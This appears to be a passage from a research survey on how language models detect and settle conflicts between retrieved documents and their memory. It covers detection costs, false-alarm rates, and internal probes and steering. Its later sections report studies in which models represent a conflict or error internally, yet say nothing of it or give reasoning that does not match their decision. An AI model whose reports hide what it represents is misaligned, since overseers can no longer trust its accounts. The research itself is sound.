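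Huo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Micro-Act*, measured a stepwise check on commercial models. At each step, the model can recall what it knows, compare this with the document, or split a complex comparison into smaller ones. The check used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 1.3 times as many output tokens as generated knowledge prompting. This added 0.6 seconds and $0.008 per question with GPT-4o, and 0.3 seconds and $0.0005 with GPT-4o-mini. Huo and colleagues say that questions without a conflict take no longer than under generated knowledge prompting, but that method already has the model write down what it knows before every answer.

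The work also grows with the document's length. The models split comparisons in about 15% of cases when the text had up to 100 tokens, and in 95% when it had more than 400 (400 tokens is less than a page). Checking each sentence in a separate request can take far more computation. A ten-page report of 5,000 words might have 250 sentences, so if every request includes the whole report for context, the model has to process 1.25 million words, unless the software can reuse its processing of the repeated text. Sending each sentence alone avoids this, but the model may then misread a sentence that depends on the ones around it.

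Chen and colleagues estimate that the five steps of Context-Driven Decomposition take about three times as much computation as an ordinary answer from a document.

### Data and retraining

A fine-tuned detector that answers only "yes" or "no" should be about as fast as the plain answer in the table, because it writes little. Most of the work is done before anyone uses it. The labels apply to only one model, so each new model has to write its own passages from memory. For the full collection of Wang and colleagues, this takes 9,083 requests and produces about 450,000 words, which is not much computation. Making sure that the altered passages contradict the originals takes human effort, and so does collecting examples that resemble the documents people will use.

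Trained components can also fail on new kinds of material. *Don't Pick a Winner* uses a small classifier to choose the final answer. An early version, trained on questions with one missing fact, scored 26.4 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) on 2,432 questions that included comparisons and counts. The language model's own conclusions would have scored 44.2. For a question about an author who had piloted steamboats, the classifier chose "Mississippi River". Most of this gap disappeared once the researchers stopped the classifier from choosing names that appeared only in the notes.

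A later version still performed poorly on ordinary prose because it had learned from database facts. On ClashEval passages, with Llama, it gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. Correcting this would require labelled passages of the same kind, so training must be repeated for each new type of document as well as each new model.

### False alarms when conflicts are rare

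On a balanced test, where half the documents contain a conflict, the false-alarm rate $f$ follows from the precision $P$ and the recall $r$:

$$f = r \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.977 and a recall of 0.930 for noticing conflicts, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 2.2%. If a share $s$ of documents contain a conflict in actual use, the share of flags that are right is

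$$\frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1-s)\,f}$$

Among 1,000 documents with 50 conflicts, the detector would raise about 47 correct flags and 21 false ones, so 69% of its flags would be right. The table repeats the calculation for other methods and conflict rates, with all figures given as percentages.

| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags right at 1% conflicts | At 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
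| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 93.0 | 2.2 | 30 | 69 | 91 | 98 |
| Four-step prompt | 72.8 | 8.7 | 8 | 31 | 68 | 89 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 63.9 | 0.1 | 83 | 96 | 99 | 99.8 |
| Comparison of two answers | 77 | 15 | 5 | 21 | 56 | 84 |

The last row describes the memory check in *ConflictRAG*. Its reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about half of the 100 test cases contained a conflict, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

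These differences don't show up in a balanced test. When 50% of cases are conflicts, the four-step prompt's flags are right 89% of the time, so it looks dependable. But when only 5% are conflicts, more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong, and a reader who checked several would probably start to ignore the rest.

False-alarm rates are likely to be higher in practice for the first three methods, because GPT-3.5 wrote the conflict-free passages itself. Search systems also usually supply several documents per question. If a question came with five sound documents and errors were independent, the fine-tuned detector would raise at least one false alarm about 10% of the time, and the four-step prompt about 37%.

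### How often real documents contradict memory

The 5% conflict rate is only an assumption. Kortukov and colleagues found much higher rates when they compared three models' closed-book answers with real passages. The table shows the percentage of questions with a conflict.

| Question set | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 82 | 80 | 78 |
| HotpotQA | 69 | 65 | 57 |
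| SQuAD | 67 | 63 | 57 |
| Natural Questions | 54 | 51 | 39 |
| TriviaQA | 33 | 27 | 15 |
| SearchQA | 28 | 24 | 14 |

These figures mostly measure how often the models' closed-book answers were wrong, since every passage contains the right answer and only wrong answers count as conflicts. The rate is highest for questions about details in particular news articles, which a model is unlikely to have memorised, and lowest for trivia. Some of the wrong answers were probably guesses. The models are old, and a current model would probably answer more of the questions correctly.

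At rates like these, nearly all of a good detector's flags would correctly identify a contradiction between the document and the model's memory. But every passage in this test is true, so every flag would be on a sound document.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 documents are false and contradict a correct memory, while the model's memory is wrong about 285 of the 950 true ones. A perfect detector would correctly flag 335 contradictions, but only 50 of the flagged documents, or 15%, would be false. The other 285 flags could still be useful because they show where the model is out of date, but the warning must not imply that the document is probably wrong.

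In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Qwen flagged a conflict on 76.9% of the records with a false fact and 12.7% of those with only correct facts. Llama flagged 45.6% and 14.2%, respectively. If 5% of records contained a false fact, about 24% of Qwen's flags and 14% of Llama's would fall on those records.

Some flags on correct records may reflect a wrong memory rather than a false alarm. Qwen's closed-book answers were wrong on 44.6% of the questions, so a detector that reliably compared the facts with its memory might have flagged far more than 12.7% of the correct records. Guessing, or the influence of the retrieved facts on the notes, may explain part of the gap.

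### Accuracy on sound documents

A check that can change the answer may do more harm than good. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Context-Driven Decomposition raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on altered documents from 63.0% to 78.1%, but on the original versions accuracy fell from 84.9% with the standard prompt to 67.2%.

If a share $p$ of documents are altered, checking all of them improves average accuracy only when

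$$67.2(1-p) + 78.1p > 84.9(1-p) + 63.0p$$

which means that $p$ must exceed 17.7/32.8, or about 54%. With 5% altered, the standard prompt would answer 83.8% of questions correctly and the five steps 67.7%. Chen and colleagues report that the two methods tie at about 72% when they take the harmonic mean of accuracy on sound and altered documents. That average gives both kinds equal importance, which would suit only a setting where about half the documents are false.

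The paper doesn't break down Gemini's errors on sound documents. One likely cause is that Gemini could answer fewer than half of these questions without a document. The five steps still require it to answer from memory and then weigh that answer against the document, so it can choose a wrong guess over a correct passage.

Other methods have a better trade-off. If a check lowers accuracy by $L$ points on sound documents and raises it by $G$ points on altered ones, it raises overall accuracy when the share of altered documents exceeds $L/(L+G)$.

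| Method and model | Loss on sound documents | Gain on altered documents | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-Driven Decomposition, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.7 | 15.1 | 54% |
| Micro-Act, GPT-4o-mini | under 2 | 24.2 | under 8% |
| Notes from memory, Qwen | 6.2 | 81.8 | 7% |
| Uninformed critic, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 14% |
| Uninformed critic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 92% |

The rows are not directly comparable. For the notes, the points are the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which favours a system that abstains instead of guessing. The critic rows compare Zhou and colleagues' debate with a plain debate, not with a single prompt. Micro-Act's large gain comes from documents on which GPT-4o-mini answered only 2.8% of questions correctly with the plain prompt and 26.9% with the check. Still, the results for the two Claude models show that the same procedure can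 be worthwhile for one model and harmful for another, so a developer would have to measure both the loss and the gain on the model they plan to use.

The loss can also be concentrated in certain subjects. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Qwen's score on sound records fell most for questions about organisations, such as who owns or runs a company. It was 16.1 points lower than with the plain answer, though with only 56 questions the true loss could be anywhere from 4 to 32 points. Facts about organisations change over time, so the model's memory of them is often out of date, and these are the questions for which people most need a recent document.

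### Checking only some documents

One way to reduce these drawbacks is to run the full check only on suspicious documents. Chen and colleagues tried this with a gate, a separate prompt instructing Gemini to rate from 0 to 1 how clearly the document and an answer from memory contradict each other. Documents that scored above 0.7 went through the five steps, and the rest got the standard prompt.

The gate sent 30% of the altered documents to the full check. Chen and colleagues calculate the average computation as 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 units per document, and accuracy was 68.5%. Sending a random 30% to the full check would be expected to give 0.7 × 63.0 + 0.3 × 78.1 = 67.5%. The one-point difference is within the margin of error, and Chen and colleagues present the result only as an illustration.

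Every document in that test was altered, so a good gate should have sent nearly all of them to the full check. Chen and colleagues do not report how many sound documents it would have sent. They chose the threshold from the scores of 100 altered documents in the same test and tried no other values. The 1.6 units also leave out the gate, which has to read every document, and the memory answer it needs for comparison. If these took another 1.4 units, the selective version would use as much computation as checking everything.

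To be worthwhile, a gate has to select altered documents much more often than sound ones. Let $r$ be the share of altered documents it sends to the check and $f$ the share of sound ones. If the check's average loss and gain also apply to the selected documents, average accuracy improves when

$$\frac{r}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{L}{G}$$

For Context-Driven Decomposition with 5% of documents altered, this ratio must exceed 22. The four-step prompt has a ratio of about 8, so using it as the gate would lower accuracy by 0.9 points. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 detector has a ratio of about 42 and would raise accuracy by 0.3 points. The chain-of-thought prompt would raise it by 0.5 points, because it selects almost no sound documents. These estimates are rough because the detection rates come from different documents and a different model. Even a perfect gate would raise accuracy by only about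 0.8 points, because so few documents are altered.

Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the errors that remain when a detector decides which documents get special treatment. They conclude that missing few conflicts should be the priority, but this holds only if false alarms are rare and the treatment does little harm. Context-Driven Decomposition raises the error rate on sound documents from 15.1% to 32.8%. A detector that sent 10% of sound documents to it would lower accuracy by 1.7 points, more than twice what perfect detection could gain.

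Hossain and colleagues had the same difficulty detecting conflicts within a model's memory, in this case between the names of former and current office-holders. Only 2% to 7% of their cases were true conflicts. They report that at such rates, any gate with a fixed threshold either misses most conflicts or produces many false alarms. Their detector did no better than chance on the smallest model.

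The gate in *ConflictRAG* sends pairs of documents to a language model only when its small networks are uncertain, so the networks' confident mistakes go uncorrected. Accuracy was at most 91.3% at the thresholds the researchers tried, from 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 95.1% when the language model judged every pair.

A developer can avoid the loss of accuracy on sound documents by running the check separately and using it only to add a warning to the answer from the standard prompt. On the test by Chen and colleagues, accuracy would stay at 84.9% for sound documents and 63.0% for altered ones. The check would still take computation and raise false alarms, and the reader would have to decide what to do about each warning.

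## What these methods do not show about how the model settles a conflict

Zhao and colleagues object that prompting or training a model to report conflicts gives no insight into how it detects and resolves them. They also complain that sentence-by-sentence checks are slow, but their first objection would hold even if the checks were instant and always right. Researchers score these methods by comparing the model's verdicts with labels, and many different internal processes could produce the same verdicts. When a developer runs the check separately, a correct warning may have had no influence on the answer shown with it.

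### The verdict, the explanation and the computation

Suppose a model is asked whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis and is given a page that says it does. The model might write a verdict, that the page conflicts with its memory, and add an explanation, such as that medical studies have found no link. Both are different from the computation that made "no" a more probable answer than "yes", which is a long series of multiplications and additions inside the network.

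The same network generates both the answer and the explanation. The explanation can be correct about knuckles but wrong about why the model answered "no". For instance, the model may have been more likely to answer "no" because most texts containing this question go on to debunk the idea.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) measured how far verdicts and behaviour can differ, though with conflicting instructions instead of documents. They gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed personas with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller. When asked directly whether one response could satisfy both personas, the models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time. When they carried out tasks under the same instructions, they stated the conflict in only 22% of responses. Another 36% of responses mentioned some tension, and 42% mentioned none.

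The form of a response also did not reliably show which persona it favoured. A judge model classed 4,348 responses as compromises, but 35% of these leaned towards one side. Rewording the double instruction changed how responses appeared to handle the conflict much more than which side they favoured. So a response can describe or display one way of settling a conflict when the model has settled it in another.

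The reasoning a model writes before its answer also does not fully show how it settles a conflict. When Luo and colleagues tested realistic requests, Claude Sonnet 5 went along with the task noticeably more often in its reasoning than in its final response, while Gemini 3.5 Flash went along more often in its final response. Such differences should be rare if the reasoning were a complete record of the decision.

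### Corrupting the written steps

One way to test whether an explanation contributes to an answer is to alter the explanation and see whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues did this with the five steps of Context-Driven Decomposition. They inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the model's written steps, then had it give a final answer. Their measure of sensitivity is the share of accuracy lost:

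$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with intact steps} - \text{accuracy with corrupted steps}}{\text{accuracy with intact steps}}$$

Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on altered documents fell from 78.1% to 28.0% when the five steps were corrupted, a relative drop (sensitivity) of 64.1%. The same corrupting sentence hardly affected Gemini's ordinary chain-of-thought answers, whose accuracy went from 63.7% to 61.1%. It also had little effect on the three Claude models when they used the five steps. Sonnet and Opus did slightly better with corrupted steps (sensitivities of −2.7% and −1.3%), and Haiku lost at most about 7% of its accuracy.

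The five steps raised accuracy on all four models, but only Gemini's answers clearly depended on what the steps contained. Chen and colleagues suggest that Claude's gains may have come from the longer output, the answer format, or the way training has taught these models to respond to multi-step prompts. So even when a model answers better after explaining itself, the explanation may not be the cause.

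Even the Gemini result is hard to interpret, because the inserted sentence combines a false claim about the documents ("No conflict exists") with an instruction to follow them ("I will trust the context completely"). Gemini may simply have followed the instruction.

The size of the drop suggests that the inserted sentence did more than cancel the benefit of noticing conflicts. With the standard prompt, which includes no check, Gemini answered 63.0% of the same questions correctly. If the sentence had only cancelled that benefit, accuracy should have fallen to about 63.0%, but it fell 35 points further.

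Chen and colleagues also cut off the model's written steps after it had stated its answer from memory, then forced it to conclude. Accuracy was 32.6%, lower than the 44.7% Gemini scored with no document. They think the cut disrupted the output format, so this test is weak evidence of whether the missing steps mattered. They regard 64.1% as a likely upper bound on the influence of the written steps.

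The Claude results could instead understate how much the model's explanation normally affects its answers. A model could notice that the inserted sentence contradicts the steps before it, ignore it, and work out the answer again. Claude Sonnet doesn't ignore such insertions in general, since it lost 20.3% of its accuracy when the same sentence was inserted into ordinary chain-of-thought. But these are single runs, and Chen and colleagues did not test the differences for significance.

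A cleaner experiment would change only the remembered answer in the second step. In the knuckle-cracking example, the researcher would replace "no" with "yes" and let the model write the remaining steps. If the final answer also changed, the model must have used the remembered answer. Chen and colleagues propose such a test for future work.

### Reading a conflict from activations

Zhao and colleagues looked for the conflict inside the network. Current language models process text in a stack of layers. At each position in the text the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update at layer $\ell$ is

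$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

where $a^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and $m^{\ell}$ is the output of a block that transforms the information at that position. The model predicts the next word from the residual stream after the last layer.

Zhao and colleagues gave Llama3-8B questions with two kinds of passage, one supporting the remembered answer and one contradicting it. They took the activations at the last position before the answer and trained a probe on each layer to tell the two cases apart:

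$$P(\text{conflict} \mid h^{\ell}) = \sigma(w \cdot h^{\ell})$$

Here $w$ is a list of learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a probability. The probe did no better than chance in the early layers. Its accuracy began to rise around the 8th layer, peaked at about 90% near the 14th, and then declined slightly.

A second probe, trained only on cases with a conflict, predicted whether the model would give the document's answer or its own. It worked best at the 16th layer. When the model was about to follow the document, its activations between the 20th and 30th layers were also more skewed, with a few values much larger than the rest. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model registers the conflict first and chooses a source afterwards.

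The probe locates a signal in the network before the model has produced a word, which a written verdict can't do. But the layer numbers are weaker evidence about the order of events than they appear, because the two probes had different tasks and different sets of examples, and their peaks are only two layers apart. The layer where a simple probe works best also may not be the layer where the model decides, since the information may have been present earlier in a form that the probe could not read.

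The main results come from a dataset made by entity substitution, so the probe, like a fine-tuned detector, may partly detect edited text. The probe's chance-level accuracy in the early layers doesn't rule this out, because detecting that a name doesn't fit its context may also take several layers.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows that a gradual rise in a probe's signal across layers can be misleading. The paper used probes to detect whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. The signal was weak in the early layers and grew through the middle of the network, as one would expect if the model were working out the logic. The probe ranked a valid case above an invalid one 96.2% of the time. With the premises removed, a probe still did so 81.7% of the time, so much of the signal came from the wording of the conclusions.

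The control also showed that the probe relied on more than wording in some cases. When the wrong conclusion used the same words as the right one but with the roles swapped, the probe scored 59.2% without the premises and 91.5% with them. Research on conflicts needs an equivalent control, such as documents that contradict one model's memory and agree with another's.

Bae and colleagues trained probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then tested them on programming tasks in which the prompt states that a familiar function is obsolete. A probe that detects a general sign of conflict should work on both kinds of material.

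In Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, probe accuracy on the programming tasks stayed close to chance (50%) at most layers. It reached 80.65% in the 8B model, somewhere in layers 18 to 21, but that is the best result from dozens of layers. The probes did well within a single subject. Bae and colleagues infer that the models rely mainly on features specific to each subject, and that a more general representation of conflict begins to appear as models grow.

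It is also unclear what these probes detect. Bae and colleagues describe the target as the source the model's answer relied on, but the data they list consist of conflicting and true statements. Detecting a conflict is a different task from predicting which source the model will follow, as the two probes of Zhao and colleagues show.

Another technique, the *logit lens*, treats the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and reads off the probability of each possible next word. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to track the gap between the two answers:

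$$\Delta_{\ell} = \log P_{\ell}(a_{\text{document}}) - \log P_{\ell}(a_{\text{memory}})$$

In every model family tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. *CoRect* (2026) reports that in over 56% of the wrong answers it examined, the right answer had been present in the middle layers before later layers overrode it. In one case the model strongly favoured the correct number, 111, partway through and then answered 5. Some of these changes may be legitimate steps in reasoning, so the 56% figure probably overstates how often a model loses an answer it had already settled on.

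### Changing the computation

A probe can show that information about a conflict is present in the model, but the model may not use it. ProbeRAG writes a probe's result back into the prompt as a marker, but a model that uses the marker may still ignore the internal signal the probe detected. Experiments that change part of the network and measure the effect on the answer give stronger evidence about whether the model uses that signal.

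Many of these experiments concern attention heads, the parts of each attention block that copy information between positions. Earlier researchers divided the influential ones into "memory heads", which promote the remembered answer, and "context heads", which promote the document's. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested this division by switching off heads in a small Gemma model as it answered questions about capitals. The prompt contained false text, either a single sentence naming the wrong city or a coherent paragraph with supporting detail.

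The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer in the single-sentence test. Each column gives the changes in probability from removing one head.

| Answer and false text | Head 8, 0 | Head 15, 6 | Head 9, 3 | Head 13, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document's answer, single sentence | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Document's answer, coherent paragraph | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
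| Remembered answer, single sentence | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Remembered answer, coherent paragraph | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

The last two heads had opposite effects in the two tests. They made the remembered answer more likely when the document was a single false sentence, but made the document's answer more likely when it was a coherent paragraph. In the single-sentence test, removing them raised the probability of the document's answer. A description of either head based on that test would be wrong for coherent paragraphs, which are closer to what people paste into a prompt.

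The effects of removing attention heads don't simply add up. With coherent false paragraphs, the unmodified model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong's explanation is that each component responds to what earlier ones have written into the residual stream, so changing an early head can change what a later one does.

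JuICE selects only attention heads that have the same effect in every kind of conflict, records their outputs in a first run, and adds scaled copies of those outputs in a second. It almost completely reversed the models' tendency to repeat false documents, even coherent ones. This is good evidence that the selected heads can determine the answer, but weaker evidence about what they do in an unmodified model. JuICE also doesn't warn the user about the conflict.

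*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) gives a similar caution about activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. If the answer changes, the copied activations contribute to it in that set-up, but this doesn't fully explain how the model reaches its answer. *Where Knowledge Collides*, which studies contradictions within a model's memory, found no single circuit that handles all of them. Its interventions were also much less effective on real contradictions than on artificial ones.

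Bae and colleagues tried steering, which means pushing the activations in a chosen direction while the model writes. They took the average activations for prompts with a conflict, $u$, and without one, $v$, and kept the part of the difference that lies along the probe's direction $\theta$, scaled to length 1:

$$s = \big((u-v)\cdot\theta\big)\,\theta \qquad\qquad h' = h \pm s$$

Adding $s$ should push the answer towards memory, and subtracting it should push the answer towards the document. If the model used the information that the probe reads, steering in this way should often change the source of the answer. Overall success rates ranged from 0% to 23.1%, depending on the model and task. For the 8B model, steering programming answers with a probe trained on questions succeeded 12.6% of the time.

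Some of the higher figures for a single direction rest on very few cases. For example, steering the 8B model towards memory on capitals had a success rate of 20%, but that model already answered from memory almost every time. The overall rate implies that only about five of the 100 prompts were left to change, so the 20% is probably one changed answer. The low rates suggest that a signal can be easy to read without having much control over the answer. However, the steering may also have been too weak, or changing a single layer may not have been enough.

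How a model settles a conflict also depends on details unrelated to either source. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the same false statement but replaced the question after it with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of…". This changed how often Qwen3-14B gave its remembered answer by 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80).

Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In one Pythia model, the share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the paragraph often had the opposite effect. They conclude that the balance between memory and document is not a stable property of a model. An explanation of the mechanism based on one prompt format may therefore not hold for another, and prompted and fine-tuned checks face the same problem.

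### Comparing what a model reports with its internal signal

Researchers could judge Zhao and colleagues' objection more easily if they compared a model's stated verdict with a probe's reading on the same documents.

| Probe | Model's verdict | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Conflict | The two agree, though they may have separate causes |
| Conflict | No conflict | The model represents the conflict but doesn't report it |
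| No conflict | Conflict | The flag has some other cause, or the probe missed the signal |
| No conflict | No conflict | The model has no relevant memory, or didn't compare it with the document |

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for conflicts between documents and memory. The closest experiment is in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), which tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on multi-step arithmetic problems. In these problems, an earlier step, presented as the model's own, sometimes contained an error, such as adding instead of multiplying.

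A probe distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. It scored above 0.91 on kinds of error that were missing from its training data, so it had learned more than how to recognize the particular errors it was trained on. Each of the four models in ordinary mode gave 258 responses, and none of these expressed doubt. A fifth set-up, with extended reasoning, hedged in 1% to 2% of responses. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models gave almost only extreme values, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low scores.

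The results are also evidence against using the probe to infer what the model decided. Among the corrupted problems, the probe could not predict which ones the model would get wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). In another test, the model redid the faulty step and continued from the new version. The probe then fired on 32% to 39% of these problems, down from nearly all, but accuracy did not improve. Goel and colleagues claim only that the signal can be decoded and leave open whether the model uses it.

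This experiment differs from a conflict with a document because the inserted error contradicts something the model could calculate, not something it remembers. The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the problems with no inserted error, so many of their wrong answers had other causes. And nobody asked them whether an earlier step was wrong, so their failure to mention an error doesn't show that they found no conflict.

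In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, which studies logical validity, a probe was right on 89.8% of trials, while the model's own answers were right on 50.0% of the same trials. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites similar findings from earlier research, including models that represent an error internally while stating the wrong answer. These results make it plausible that a model can represent a conflict with a document internally and still report none. Here too, it is hard to know how much of the probe's success reflects wording.

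A good comparison would depend on where researchers measure the conflict signal. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* distinguishes a conflict that exists in the input from one that is active as the model writes a particular word, and trains a probe to detect the second kind at every word. A researcher could use such a probe to check whether the signal is active when the model writes "no conflict". Changing the signal and seeing whether the verdict changes would then show whether the two are connected.

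All of this requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. Chen and colleagues' test needs only the text, so it is one of the few options outsiders have for closed models.

### Whether a warning needs a mechanism

A flag can be useful even if nobody knows how the model produced it, because readers can look up the disputed fact and developers can measure how often the flags are right. Not knowing is a bigger problem when people treat the model's account of a conflict as evidence of why it gave its answer.

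Researchers can predict a good deal about how models handle conflicts without looking inside them. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models false statements about 450 facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false statement 99.1% of the time when it simply preceded the question, and 85.1% of the time when the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation.

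In this second set-up, all five models held on to well-known facts more often than obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, adopted the false statement for 84.6% of the most obscure facts and 53.8% of the most popular. Telling the models to use their own knowledge lowered the rate at which they adopted false statements from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. These patterns predict which answer a model will give, and a similar study could look for patterns in when a model flags a contradiction.

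Such predictions are only safe for material that resembles the test, and the experiments with wording and irrelevant paragraphs show that small changes can alter the outcome. Understanding the mechanism could help predict when flags will fail on new material. For example, a detector that responds to signs of editing would probably miss a fluently written false statement that a comparison with the model's memory would catch.

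Knowing the mechanism would also help explain why a model didn't flag a contradiction, because the output looks the same in each of the following cases. The model may never have learned the fact, in which case no prompt will help and the reader needs another source. If it has learned the fact but doesn't compare it with the document, a prompt that forces the comparison might work. If it makes the comparison but doesn't report the result, a developer could train it to report conflicts or show the internal signal directly to the user.
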